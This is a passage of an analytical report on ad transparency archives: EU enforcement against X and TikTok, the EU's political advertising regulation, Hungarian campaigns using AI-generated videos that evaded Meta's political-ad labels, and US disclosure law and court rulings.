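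X said that naming private individuals who paid for ads would violate their privacy, and that anyone who wanted a withheld name could request it through an online form. The Commission pointed out that the law protects the personal data of an ad's audience but expressly requires the archive to name the payer. It also argued that advertisers are more likely to follow the rules when they know the public can see their names, but it cited no evidence for this.

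X's final defence relied on its independent audit, which the DSA requires very large platforms to have every year. The 2024 audit concluded that X complied with its duty to compile and publish an archive. The Commission said that it does not have to accept an auditor's opinion, and quoted findings from elsewhere in the report. The auditors had been unable to get the API to work, and they described the search results as "overly challenging for the average user". It is difficult to see how those findings support a favourable conclusion.

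Yet this auditor, FTI Consulting, was tougher than most. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* says its opinions on X were relatively critical, including on matters the Commission was investigating, and reports that X then hired a different firm, BDO. The 2025 audit drew no conclusions about obligations covered by the Commission's proceedings, so it left out the ad archive.

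### The fine and what followed

The Commission fined X €120 million, including €35 million for its ad archive. The rest was for the blue "verified" checkmark and for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Commission found that X had broken Article 39 intentionally or at least negligently, for at least 27 months. On 16 February 2026, X, xAI Holdings and Elon Musk each challenged the decision at the EU's General Court, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. Under the decision, a company that appeals must still pay the fine provisionally or provide a financial guarantee.

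Work on repairing the archive continued despite the appeal. The decision gave X 90 working days to submit an action plan. It told the company to consider searches covering all the required information, results visible on the site itself, shorter waits, full retention for a year, and an API free of technical or contractual barriers.

The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) describes X's promises in more general terms: better search features, faster responses, more information about ads and access through an API. An outside auditor will check the changes. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, reviewed the plan in June. It found the changes partly adequate but the audit arrangements insufficient, and therefore judged the whole plan insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan anyway in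 mid-July, after specifying several points that X must take into account.

The Board's worry about the audit seems well founded, because X's earlier auditor approved the archive even though it could not use the API. A useful audit would repeat Bouchaud's test on ads that people saw months earlier, including some from accounts that have since disappeared. X has six months from July, until January 2027, to make the changes, and the audit comes after that. By then the duty will have applied to X for more than three years and four months.

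### Other archives under the same law

Mozilla and CheckFirst found no fully functional archive among the 12 they examined in the 2024 stress test, and those of X and the shopping platform AliExpress were the worst. They ran the tests in December 2023 and January 2024, using criteria drawn from Article 39 and from guidelines that Mozilla and other experts had written in 2019. AliExpress required users to log in, and neither it nor Snapchat had an API. Pinterest's data had errors and omissions, and Google still offered no keyword search six years after opening its first archive. Some archives were hard to find because users could reach them only through the platform's terms and conditions.

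The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in 2024 and announced preliminary findings against its ad archive in May 2025. On the day it fined X, it closed the matter without a fine by accepting binding commitments from TikTok. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*, the commitments addressed all of the Commission's concerns. TikTok promised to show each ad as it appears in users' feeds, including its links, and to update the archive within 24 hours. It also promised more search options and more data on targeting and audiences.

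TikTok had between two and twelve months to carry out its commitments, depending on the commitment. *Stress Testing Advertising Repositories* (2026), by the Austrian research institute ÖIAT, reports that TikTok had carried out none of them by April 2026, four months after the agreement. If the period began when the Commission accepted the commitments, the first deadlines had already passed by then, and the last fall in December 2026.

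ÖIAT made that observation in its AdWatch project, which tested four archives in March and April 2026 against 13 criteria based on Article 39 and found that none fully complied.

| | Meta | TikTok | Google | Snapchat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by words in the ad | Yes, but unreliable | Yes, but often fails | No | No |
| Ad content | Complete | No description, hashtags or link | Complete | Link sometimes missing |
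| Targeting criteria | Age, gender, location | Age, gender, country, sometimes interests and behaviour | Broad categories only | Age, gender |
| People reached | Exact figure | Wide range | Wide range, one country at a time | Exact figure |

X had told the Commission that other platforms offered similarly limited searches, and the Commission had answered that one company's failure does not excuse another's. X's claim was still partly true of Google and Snapchat. Google's users could search only by advertiser or web address, and Snapchat's only by an advertiser's exact username. Google's archive also did not show whether an advertiser had selected people by age or by gender, because it put both under "demographic characteristics".

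The testers also searched each archive for ads they had seen in the platform's feed. They could not find most of the Snapchat ads, and ads sometimes disappeared from Meta's library. ÖIAT does not say how many ads its testers looked for, so readers cannot compare its results for the four platforms with the 58% found on X. It cites reporting by Reuters as an indication that Meta deliberately removed fraudulent ads from its library to make them seem less common. Snapchat's archive was almost unusable in March but improved considerably in April, although the Commission had made no finding against it under Article 39.

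All four archives failed on commercial posts by users. Google had no section for them, and the sections on Meta, TikTok and Snapchat were nearly useless because creators seldom declared their posts as commercial. Mozilla cites an EU investigation in which 97% of influencers published commercial content but only 20% systematically disclosed it. Article 39 ended the reliance on self-declaration for ordinary ads, since platforms know which ads they have sold. But a platform may not know when somebody pays an influencer to post, so the completeness of its archive still depends on influencers declaring those posts.

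Advertisers on all four platforms also still declare the names of the payer and the beneficiary themselves. Google and Meta check the identity of some advertisers, but many others could run ads without a check.

### The planned guidelines

On 4 November 2026, the Commission began work on the guidelines that X had complained did not exist. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (2026) reports that the Commission invited evidence from researchers, journalists, civil society groups, platforms and the advertising industry until 2 December. Mozilla and CheckFirst had asked for guidelines in April 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Regulatory Authority for Audiovisual and Digital Communication publishes analysis of implementation* (2026) records that the French regulator Arcom published its own analysis of the archives in July 2026.

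Whether the Commission adopts ÖIAT's recommendations will be a good test of how ambitious the guidelines are. ÖIAT wants keyword search across the full text of every ad as a minimum, mandatory identity checks for advertisers, and regular independent comparisons between the ads people see and the ads an archive returns. Full-text search would settle the dispute between X and the Commission over "multicriteria" searches. The regular comparisons would take more work, because someone has to collect ads from users' screens and look them up again months later, but only a check of this kind revealed how much was missing from X's archive.

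## Political ads in the European Union after the 2025 rules, and Hungary's 2026 election

Article 39 of the DSA covers every kind of ad but does not require platforms to publish what an advertiser spent. The European Union went further for political ads in its regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising (TTPA), which has applied in full since 10 October 2025. By then, Google and Meta, two of the largest platforms, had officially stopped selling political ads in the EU.

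### What the regulation requires

Under the TTPA, an ad is political if it comes from a political actor, such as a party, a candidate or a member of a government, unless it is purely private or commercial. An ad from anyone else is political if it is "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or the making of laws and regulations. A charity's ad for an animal welfare bill could count. As in Meta's system, the process starts with sponsors, who must declare whether their ads are political.

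Each political ad must carry a label and a transparency notice. The notice names the sponsor, whoever controls the sponsor, and the payer if that is someone else. It states how much was spent, whether the money was public or private, and whether it came from inside the EU. It also gives the dates, the election or law concerned and, where feasible, the number of views. Publishers must keep the notices for seven years, whereas the DSA requires only one year.

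Two other fields in the notice are relevant to AI. The notice must state whether the publisher stopped an earlier version of the ad for breaking the regulation, which could help outsiders track an ad that keeps reappearing. It must also explain any use of AI to choose the audience, but it has no field for whether AI made the ad itself. The Commission could add one without a new law, because the regulation lets it add to the list of required information when readers need more to understand an ad's context and aims.

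The rules let a platform use personal data to target a political ad only if it collected the data from the people concerned and they gave explicit, separate consent for this purpose. A platform may not profile people using sensitive data, such as political opinions, or target anyone it knows to be at least a year below voting age. In the three months before an election, sponsors based or controlled outside the EU generally may not buy ads about it. Journalists, vetted researchers, election observers, civil society groups and political actors can request the records behind an ad and should get an answer within a month.

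### The European archive is still a pilot

The regulation also creates a single European archive, which will include political ads from smaller websites as well as large platforms. Large platforms must provide access to each ad as soon as it is published, and other online publishers must do so within 72 hours. The public must be able to search by several criteria at once, and each ad must stay available for seven years after it last ran.

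The archive is not yet fully running. The Commission adopted its technical rules on 9 April 2026, three days before Hungary voted, and opened a pilot on 12 October. The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reports that publishers take part voluntarily and that their obligations start only when the archive officially opens, on a date the Commission has not announced. The European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* lists the information the archive will store but not the number of ads in the pilot. The pilot probably holds few ads, since nobody has to submit any and Google and Meta say they no longer sell political ads in the EU.

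Liberties, a Berlin-based civil liberties group, had warned about this delay. The draft plan gave platforms "sufficient time" to adapt without specifying how long, and the final rules still set no number of weeks or months. The data format was also unfinished in the spring. *Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising (TTPA)* (2026), by SEMIC, the EU initiative developing the format, describes version 0.0.3 as a draft.

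The technical rules leave some doubt about whether the archive will preserve the ads themselves. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/818* (2026), an entry consists of the notice, its language, a permanent link where one exists, and information that identifies the ad. That information could be the ad's text, a transcript, links to its media files, or just a number assigned by the publisher. An entry for a deepfake might then contain no copy of the video. X's archive also relied on links, and its entries lost their content when advertisers deleted their posts. The TTPA requires a hosting service that keeps the ads available, however, so the finished archive will have to do more than the technical minimum. The rules for corrections are better because a publisher that changes an entry must keep its identifier and give it a new version number, which could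 let users see that something changed.

### Why Google and Meta stopped selling political ads

Google announced its withdrawal in November 2024 and completed it on 22 September 2025. Meta announced its own in July 2025 and stopped on 6 October. *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising* (Bressanelli and Bernardi, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, quotes Google's explanation that the law defined political ads too broadly for the company to recognise them reliably in such large numbers. Meta called the requirements unworkable.

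Google's complaint has some substance. Its own rules had covered only a narrow class of election ads in the EU, and Bressanelli and Bernardi agree that the official guidance on issue ads is hard to apply. Researchers applying Facebook's definition had also disagreed about how to classify many ads. But *The Houdini Ads*, a study by Hunyadi, Krekó and colleagues (2025) for the Budapest think tank Political Capital, points out that a company that bans political ads still has to recognise them. With a ban, it avoids collecting consent, publishing notices and tracing funds for ads it would otherwise have accepted. Avoiding this work explains the withdrawal better than the difficulty of classification does.

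The Commission has said that the TTPA does not prohibit political advertising and that it is monitoring the companies' decisions. In its DSA election guidelines, it tells platforms that ban political ads to use efficient verification systems and enforce the ban properly. In November 2026, it opened a consultation on updating those guidelines, partly because of generative AI (European Commission, *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*).

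### The loss of Google's historical records

Google also removed its archive of past EU political ads from public view. Bressanelli and Bernardi confirm that seven years of records disappeared and that users can no longer select the EU as a region. The lost period includes the 2019 and 2024 European elections.

Some of the ads remained in Google's general ad archive under other headings. Liberties' *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026) reports that Google moved 60% to 70% of the ads it had once labelled political into non-political categories. Hunyadi and colleagues found identical ads under different labels and could not establish Google's criteria. Without the political label or a keyword search, researchers must already know an advertiser's name to find its ads. These ads may also disappear, because Google stopped running political ads in September 2025 and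 the DSA's one-year retention period has since run out for them. Google may still hold the records privately, but outsiders can no longer use them to compare a new campaign with an old one.

### Self-reporting in the Netherlands

Until the European archive opens, the public depends largely on what advertisers and publishers choose to post elsewhere. The Dutch election of October 2025 was an early test. Media industry associations had set up a shared website for political ad notices. *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025), by the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, examined 65 campaigns that had reported their advertising.

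Only 43 of the 65 campaigns (66%) named the media they had used. The three largest that did not had spent more than €3.2 million in total, including €2.4 million by the party D66, the biggest spender in the election. Most reports also lacked the ads' texts, images and videos, and the criteria advertisers had used to choose an audience.

The system was only weeks old, and leaving out the medium may not have broken the law. The TTPA's list of what a notice must contain does not include the medium, presumably because the notice is supposed to accompany a particular ad. When the notice appears on a website without the ad, a reader can learn that D66 spent €2.4 million but not where the ads ran or what they said. AlgoSoc considers self-reporting worse than Meta's and Google's earlier archives, which it calls flawed but functional. That seems right for anyone studying what campaigns told voters.

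### Ninety-four ads against Péter Magyar

Hungary was a harder test of the bans because Fidesz, its ruling party since 2010, had relied heavily on online ads. Fidesz had outspent every other EU party on Google and Meta in the 2024 European elections. In the first nine months of 2025, the Hungarian government, Fidesz and their allies paid for 87% of the HUF 4.1 billion (€10.6 million) that political advertisers spent on the two platforms in Hungary. Fidesz trailed the opposition party TISZA, led by Péter Magyar, before the election of 12 April 2026.

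Most of the big political advertisers disappeared from both platforms after the bans. One that continued was the National Resistance Movement, known by its Hungarian initials NEM, which Political Capital describes as a proxy organised by the government. In one of its cartoons, a fox warned animals living beside the river Tisza about a property tax. Hungarians would recognise the reference to the Tisza party and the government's claim about its tax plans, but the cartoon didn't mention an election. Other videos were open attacks, including a deepfake that showed Magyar in a straitjacket, speaking incoherently.

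Krekó and Molnár report in a follow-up, also titled *The Houdini Ads*, that NEM ran 94 ads for nine AI-generated videos on Meta's platforms between 10 October 2025 and 15 February 2026. Meta had labelled 89 of the ads political by mid-February. Monitors published counts at three points in the campaign.

| Date of count | NEM ads since the ban | Labelled political by then | Minimum spent on labelled ads |
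|---|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2025 | 76 | 47 (62%) | HUF 24.7 million (€64,300) |
| Mid-February 2026 | 94 | 89 (95%) | HUF 56 million (€148,360) |
| Late March 2026 | 183 | 84% | HUF 73 million (about €200,000) |

Liberties took the March figures from Political Capital for a later brief. The figures cover political ads in general, so they may include some that did not promote AI videos.

Spending was probably well above these minimums. Meta publishes spending in ranges, and in Hungary the highest range starts at HUF 1 million (€2,600) and has no upper limit. Of the 47 ads labelled by December, 21 were in that range. The minimum counts each as HUF 1 million, so they account for HUF 21 million of the 24.7 million total, however much NEM paid.

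Labelling the 89 ads took up to four months, but the time for each ad is unknown. Of the first 47, ten ran for less than an hour and 18 for at least a week. Meta labelled 21 of 30 versions of one video but not the other nine, although the versions differed only in their target audience. It did not stop any of the six ads for another video, released on 28 November, before their week-long campaign ended. Only five of NEM's ads were still unlabelled in February, so Meta must have later labelled at least ten of these 15 ads (nine for the first video and six for the second).

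A late label shows what an advertiser spent, but only after people have seen the ad. The four most popular videos had 28, 17, 10 and 10 million views in a country of fewer than 10 million people, so many views must have been repeats. Comparable videos that NEM did not advertise had between 14,000 and 57,000 views. NEM may have chosen its most promising videos to promote, but that could hardly explain a difference of more than a hundredfold.

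### New pages and repeated ads

Advertisers other than NEM also got past the ban. Between 1 January and 11 February 2026, Political Capital found 457 ads from pages affiliated with three parties. Fidesz pages had placed 456 of them, and TISZA pages had placed none. Meta had labelled 31% of the Fidesz ads political by 13 February and 71% by 16 February, so a researcher's count of Fidesz ads labelled political would have more than doubled in three days.

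Other campaigns used pages with no visible connection to a party. Three pages that looked like lifestyle or local news pages ran 1,257 ads featuring the justice minister, Bence Tuzson, who was standing for parliament. Meta labelled 45 of these ads political. In Tuzson's constituency, a page called "Not Our War" ran 129 ads for AI-generated videos about war. By mid-February, Meta had removed only 15 of those ads, reportedly for violent images rather than political content.

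The clearest example of Meta's method is the campaign by Kutyakalandok ("dog adventures"), a page whose AI-generated videos promoted small opposition parties against TISZA's candidate in that constituency. The parties denied any connection with it. *The Enforcement Gap* (Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues), a report by the civil society group Alliance4Europe and Political Capital, counted 121 ads for five videos between 20 February and 10 April. Meta classified every one as political. In 96% of observed cases, when an ad ended, the page published the same content again under a new number on the same day or the next. At one point, the page was running 17 ads for a single video.

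Meta kept treating each copy as a new case. It did not appear to match identical videos or penalise the page more heavily, so the campaign ran almost continuously for 50 days. The definition of a political ad is a poor excuse for letting the copies run, because Meta had already applied it to the first ad and matching exact copies would require no further judgement.

### What monitors could not reconstruct

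The monitors worked almost entirely from Meta's library, and Voltsichina and colleagues identify four things it did not tell them.

| Missing from the library | What outsiders could not establish |
|---|---|
| When Meta classified an ad as political | How long Meta took to recognise it |
| Whether Meta removed the ad or it expired | How often Meta stopped a campaign early |
| Whether the ad carried an AI label | Whether Meta followed its own rules on AI |
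| Who operated the page | Whether the same people ran several pages |

The first two gaps also affect the monitors' own figures. Hunyadi and colleagues describe the 47 NEM ads as removed, and use the time each one ran to show how slowly Meta acted. If the library does not distinguish removal from expiry, some of the 18 ads that ran for a week or more may have reached their planned end and been labelled afterwards. The figures show how long people could see the ads, but only roughly indicate when Meta intervened. If the library dated each label and each removal, researchers could tell when Meta acted.

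Because the operators' names were missing, they could easily start again. On 30 March, a profile named Károly Spingler appeared with a photograph of a Russian businessman. Within days it had placed at least 34 ads costing more than HUF 1.89 million, mostly praising the government or attacking TISZA. Meta removed many of them, but Liberties reports that they reached at least 6.8 million users. That figure may count some people more than once if it adds up the audiences of separate ads. In another case, a page created overnight took over a campaign that Meta had just removed, and Meta did not appear to connect the two.

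### Reports to Google and TikTok

Alliance4Europe and its partners also compared how the platforms handled material that broke their rules.

| Platform | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Political ads | Highest removal rate of the three; average response under one day, one to two hours on election day |
| Google | 15 reported ads | None removed (0%); no written reply |
| TikTok | A reported network of 105 accounts | TikTok found no violations and gave no explanation |

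The rows aren't fairly comparable, because fifteen ads is a small sample and a network of fake accounts is harder to assess than an ad. But the Google ads were substantially identical to material that Meta had already removed, so their content can't easily explain the difference. Google had filed similar political ads under headings such as "Autos and Vehicles" and "Consumer Electronics".

Outsiders could check much less on Google and TikTok than on Meta. Google deletes ads that break its rules from its public archive once it terminates them, while Meta keeps them, so a monitor has to save a Google ad while it is running. On TikTok, Liberties searched the 2026 ads for "Orbán Viktor", "Magyar Péter" and "Tisza Párt" and found nothing. A search for "Fidesz" returned 29 ads, most of them hard to classify, and the archive had no clear trace of ads that TikTok had removed. Liberties found no reports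 of large-scale evasion on Google's YouTube, but it rightly does not conclude that there was none.

### Hidden from view or easier to prove?

One reading of these events is that the TTPA pushed political advertising out of public view. Google and Meta stopped accepting political ads because of the regulation, and Google's records disappeared. The remaining advertisers had a reason to disguise their ads, and there is no public spending figure for an ad that Meta doesn't recognise as political. Some campaigning also moved to influencers, whose paid posts don't appear in the ad archives unless someone pays the platform to promote them. Parties that obeyed the ban lost a way to reach voters, while Fidesz pages kept running ads.

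The other reading is that Meta's archive made it possible to prove the abuse. Monitors could count the ads, compare 30 versions of one video and see that Kutyakalandok kept relaunching its five videos, even though they often didn't know who was behind the page. They published the first NEM figures almost four months before the vote. For ads on Meta, this reading is more convincing, but the credit belongs mainly to the DSA. It requires the archive to include every ad, so the NEM videos were there even while Meta considered them non-political. In most of the world, any that Meta failed to classify as political would have disappeared from the archive once they stopped running.

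For Google, the evidence supports the first reading. Its archive is subject to the same DSA article, but that article exempts some information about ads a platform has removed. Google's deletions leave nothing to count, so a platform can look cleaner than Meta because it keeps a poorer record. In January 2026, Hungary's justice ministry responded to a freedom of information request about its TTPA authority and penalties that it "does not process data" on them. During the official campaign, Hungary still had no working authority to act on the proof.

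The TTPA could close part of this gap. It requires the information in a political ad's notice to remain available for seven years when the publisher removes the ad. It is unsettled whether this applies to a platform that says it doesn't carry political ads. Liberties argues that it must, because the platform published the ad and was paid for it, and Bressanelli and Bernardi also want such ads in the European archive. Their view fits the text, which defines political advertising by its source and purpose, regardless of the platform's policy. Liberties also wants a record of ads that platforms reject before publication, which would go further, since the European archive covers only published ads.

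Even full compliance would leave a weakness that Kutyakalandok could exploit. The notice has a field for earlier versions of an ad, but it covers only those that a publisher stopped for breaking the regulation, and Meta might say that it removed these ads for breaking its own policy. The regulation also makes the sponsor responsible for supplying this information, so the people who relaunched the same videos for 50 days would have had to report the earlier removals themselves.

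## United States law: broadcast political files, state archive laws and free speech

The European rules have a much older American counterpart. Since 1938 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US broadcasters, has required each station to keep a public record, called a political file, of the airtime that candidates ask to buy. People once had to visit the station to read its file, but in 2012 the FCC began moving the files online.

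Under section 315(e) of the Communications Act, the file must cover requests to buy airtime made by candidates or by anyone whose ad concerns a national political matter. The station records who made the request, which candidate, election or issue the ad is about, the price, and when the ad aired. If the buyer is an organisation, the file also names its executives or directors. The station must also record whether it accepted or refused the request, whereas Meta's library shows nothing about a political ad that Meta stops before it runs. Stations must keep the file for at least two years.

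The political file does not include the ad itself. A reader can find out what a group paid for an ad during the evening news, but needs a recording from elsewhere to see whether the ad contained a deepfake. Cable and satellite services must also keep political files, but newspapers, websites, social media and online streaming services do not have to.

### The 2024 proposal to record AI use

In July 2024 the FCC voted 3–2, along party lines, to propose disclosure rules for AI-generated content in political ads. The FCC's *Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content in Political Advertisements* (2024) would require a station to ask each political advertiser whether an ad contained AI-generated content, according to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury. If the advertiser said yes, the station would broadcast a notice immediately before or during the ad and add a note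 to its political file. The proposal did not ban any content. FCC chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel argued that "the public has a right to know" when a campaign uses AI to create an ad, as reported in TV Technology's *FCC Takes First Step in Effort to Require Disclosure of AI-Generated Content*.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group, supported the plan but thought the notice too vague. EPIC's *Comment on Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content in Political Advertisements* (2024) points out that viewers would hear the same notice for an AI-written jingle as for a deepfake of a candidate. An advertiser could even add harmless AI content to an ad so that the notice cast doubt on genuine footage in it. EPIC wanted notices to name the part AI had made and stations to record any watermarks in the political file.

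Opponents objected to the rule's legality, effects and timing. FIRE (2024), a free-speech organisation, argued that the FCC had no statutory or constitutional authority to adopt it. FIRE also expected the notices to mislead viewers and political rivals to abuse the complaints process. Americans for Prosperity (2024), a conservative advocacy group, stressed that AI helps small campaigns reach larger audiences. Carr (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, said the proposal echoed a Democratic Party initiative and came too close to an election.

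Several of these objections are much stronger against the notice than against the file entry. FIRE observed, for example, that broadcasters must run political ads without altering them. A notice during the ad might alter it, but a file entry would not. However, the entry would have depended on the advertiser's own answer, which readers could not have checked because the file holds no copy of the ad. The rule would also not have covered the internet, which S&P Global's *US broadcasters mull impact to political ads from FCC's AI effort* (2024) describes as the main channel for AI-made ads. Carr became the FCC's chairman in January 2025, and the plan appears to have remained a proposal.

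### Two state laws for online platforms

Maryland and Washington State tried to fill the gap for online political ads. Maryland passed its law in May 2018 in response to Russian interference in the 2016 election. It applied to any website or app that sold political ads and had at least 100,000 monthly visitors, including newspapers' sites. Washington has required sellers of political advertising to let the public inspect their records for decades, and in 2018 it specified how this applied to digital platforms. The Washington Administrative Code's *Commercial advertisers* sets out the current rules.

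| | Broadcast political file | Maryland's law | Washington's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the record | Anyone | Anyone for payer and price; the state elections board for the rest | Anyone |
| Copy of the ad | No | Board only | Yes |
| Audience and impressions | No | Board only | Yes |
| Use of AI | No | No | Only tools supplied by the ad's seller |
| Kept for | At least 2 years | At least 1 year after the election | At least 5 years after the election |

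A platform in Washington can publish the records online or send them to whoever asks, within two business days. Under the AI entry added in 2024, Meta would have to record a deepfake that an advertiser made with Meta's own tools, but not one made with another company's generator. Meta's policy for advertisers has the opposite gap, since it asks them to declare only other companies' tools. Washington partly makes up for the gap in its rule through the Washington State Register's *WSR 24-12-019* (2024), which requires buyers to name in their campaign spending reports the vendor whose software created any synthetic media.

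Meta paid a $200,000 penalty in December 2018 for incomplete answers to two requests under Washington's law. It then banned ads about the state's own elections, though such ads kept appearing. Between 2019 and 2021 three people made 12 further requests, and Meta again left out required details, such as exact prices and the audiences targeted. The state sued. A judge found incomplete records for 411 ads and counted each one twice, because different people had asked for the same ads. At the maximum of $10,000 per violation, tripled because the judge found the violations intentional, the penalty came to:

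2 × 411 × $10,000 × 3 = $24.66 million

Legal costs, which were also tripled, brought the total to $35.2 million. The Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *Washington state Supreme Court affirms $25M judgment against Facebook* (2026) describes the penalty as probably the largest for a campaign-finance violation in US history.

### The free-speech argument against platform archives

Newspapers challenged Maryland's law before anyone had enforced it against them, and won. The fullest version of the constitutional objection is in *The Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), a unanimous decision by three judges of the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

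The court first reasoned that Maryland was compelling speech, because the First Amendment protects a right to stay silent and the state was making newspapers publish statements they would not otherwise have made. Maryland argued that it wanted only "a line or two of factual information", but the judges answered that the Constitution protects people from having to state facts as well as opinions. They added that Americans have a long tradition of anonymous political argument.

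That argument alone would also rule out disclosure rules for candidates and political groups, which US courts have upheld since *Buckley v. Valeo* in 1976. Courts have upheld those rules on the assumption that disclosure burdens speakers but doesn't stop them from speaking. According to the Fourth Circuit, this assumption holds for campaigns, which will put up with paperwork to win, but not for companies that merely carry ads. A newspaper sells space to earn money, so if only political ads bring extra costs and legal risks, it has a reason to sell the space to someone else. A state could therefore reduce political advertising without banning any of it.

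There was some evidence that disclosure laws lead platforms to stop taking political ads. Google had stopped taking state and local election ads in Maryland, and a candidate for the state legislature said that this had hurt his campaign. Meta's *Application to the Hon. Elena Kagan for an Extension of Time* (2026) says that Google and Yahoo adopted bans like Meta's in Washington. The platforms' later withdrawal from political advertising in the EU followed the same pattern. But platforms also ban political ads for other reasons. The judges noted that Twitter had just given up political ads worldwide, a decision unconnected with Maryland's law.

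Maryland also had to show that its law suited its purpose, and its case on this point was particularly weak. The main purpose was to stop foreign interference, but the state conceded that Russia had exerted its influence "primarily through unpaid posts", which the law did not cover. The law also missed most of the Russian ads that reached Maryland voters, because they stirred up anger about subjects such as race or guns without mentioning a candidate. It did cover newspapers as small as *The Cecil Whig*, although Maryland could not name one foreign political ad on a news site.

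The state compared its law to the broadcast political file rules, which the US Supreme Court had upheld in *McConnell v. FEC* (2003). The appeal judges rejected the comparison because broadcasters use scarce frequencies under a government licence, while the internet has almost unlimited room. They suggested putting the duties on ad buyers instead, and the newspapers had not challenged the parts of the law that did so. The ruling protects only the publishers who sued, and the judges expressly declined to discuss social media.

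### How Washington's justices answered it

Meta made much the same argument in Washington and lost. In *State of Washington v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), decided on 18 June, six of the Washington Supreme Court's nine justices found no First Amendment violation, but those six split evenly over which test to apply.

| Test | What the state must show | Justices |
|---|---|---|
| Deferential scrutiny | The rule requires a business to give facts, reasonably serves to prevent deception and is not unduly burdensome | Three: Meta loses |
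| Exacting scrutiny | The rule is closely related to an important interest and narrowly tailored, though a gentler rule might exist | Three: Meta loses |
| Strict scrutiny | The rule serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means | Three: probably the right test, but a trial must first establish the burden |

The justices who applied exacting scrutiny regarded Meta's ban on political ads as its own business decision. They wrote that the law exists to inform voters about ads, not to ensure that there are many of them. The dissenters replied that the loss of a cheap advertising channel is the kind of burden a court should weigh. The dissent is more persuasive on this point, since small campaigns lose the channel no matter who is formally responsible for closing it.

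An expert for the state estimated that adding a Washington section to Meta's Ad Library would cost about $200,000. Meta offered no estimate of its own, even after more than two years of gathering evidence. It already collected all the required data, had built special sections for other countries, and admitted at the hearing that it could comply.

Meta's expert explained why finding the ads would be difficult. Nearly 7,000 people ran for state, judicial and county offices in 2020, no single database listed them all, and many candidates had too few ads to train software on. Answering individual requests also meant searching for the ads, removing sensitive data and having lawyers check the result. The dissenters wanted a trial to test these claims. Automatic publication would avoid most of the work of answering requests, but Meta would still have to recognise the ads.

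Meta proposed that the law should cover only ads that buyers identify as political. The justices who applied exacting scrutiny rejected this because some buyers would mislabel their ads, though they did not know how many. The 2022 audit of Facebook's library suggests that the number is small in normal times but rises sharply once the platform suspends political ads. Meta has had a similar ban in Washington since 2018, so buyers who declare a political ad there can expect Meta to refuse it. An archive based on declarations would therefore miss most of the political ads that still run there.

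The same justices also explained why duties on buyers are not enough. A platform knows who saw an ad, which the campaign may not, and the public can check the platform's records against the campaign's. Meta objected that only three people had used the law, but one of them was a journalist, who can report what a single request reveals to thousands of readers.

The penalty stood only because no majority agreed to change it. Three of the justices who ruled against Meta would have counted each ad once, which would have halved the fine to $12.33 million. On 13 November, Meta asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case (*Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, 2026). In the meantime, a state judge has suspended an order for full compliance, according to Law360's *Meta Wins Stay Of Wash. Ad Case Amid High Court Cert. Bid*.

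### Other rulings since Maryland's defeat

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that, among other things, required platforms to tell users why they had removed a post, much like the DSA's statement of reasons requirement. The Court did not decide whether the laws were valid, but three of the Washington justices read its opinion as favouring the deferential test for factual disclosures by platforms.

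A federal appeals court was stricter the same year in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. California had required platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because the law made companies reveal their opinions on contested subjects.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI election content after the maker of a parody video about Kamala Harris sued. The law allowed parody if it was labeled, but the required label would have filled his video's entire screen. An archive entry does not obscure the message in this way.

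Meta cites *NRSC v. FEC* (2026), a Supreme Court case about limits on party spending, to argue more broadly that only preventing corruption can justify burdens on political speech, and that details such as an ad's audience have nothing to do with corruption. If the Supreme Court applied that reasoning to disclosure, political ad archives would lose their main justification. The Court would also have to depart from *Citizens United* (2010), which upheld disclosure rules because they help voters judge who is speaking to them.

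### Which archive duties could survive

Disclosure duties are legally safest when they fall on campaigns themselves. A state could require a campaign to report that it used AI and which tool it used, as Washington does, and courts would probably treat this like other campaign-finance disclosure. But this relies on campaigns to declare their own AI use.

A disclosure duty on large platforms is most likely to survive in court if it covers facts they already hold, including the ad, payer, price, dates and audience. Six Washington justices accepted such a duty, but they did not share a reason that would guide other courts. An AI field could also be limited to facts, such as whether a file contains a particular watermark or whether the advertiser declared AI use. A platform can report these without expressing an opinion. A requirement to judge whether an ad was "deceptive" or "misinformation"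 would be much harder to defend after *X Corp. v. Bonta*. Paget's *(Synthetic) Stump Speech* proposes a repository recording the synthetic content of political ads, which would have the best chance in court if its fields were purely factual.

News publishers and small websites should probably be exempt, given the Maryland ruling. Legislators could also drop details of little use to voters, such as whether a sponsor paid by debit or credit card, and require automatic publication instead of setting a two-day deadline for answering individual requests.

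An archive of all ads, like the one EU law requires, might be easier to defend than an archive of political ads alone. It would not single out political speech, and because the burden would be the same for every ad, platforms would have no special reason to refuse political ones. Meta would also not need to recognise ads for 7,000 candidates. But platforms could still object that the law compels speech, and a state would have to explain why the public needs records of ads for ordinary products. None of these rulings addresses a law that covers all ads.

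Unpaid posts would be the hardest to include. Maryland left them out partly because it doubted that it could constitutionally regulate anonymous commenters. A platform that sells an ad can report the buyer and the payment, but to record who is behind an unpaid post, it would have to identify a speaker who has bought nothing. Investigators of AI-run personas most need to know who is behind them, but a law that forced posters to reveal their identity would also expose people who have good reasons to write anonymously.

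## Counting AI-made political ads in the United States, 2024 to 2026

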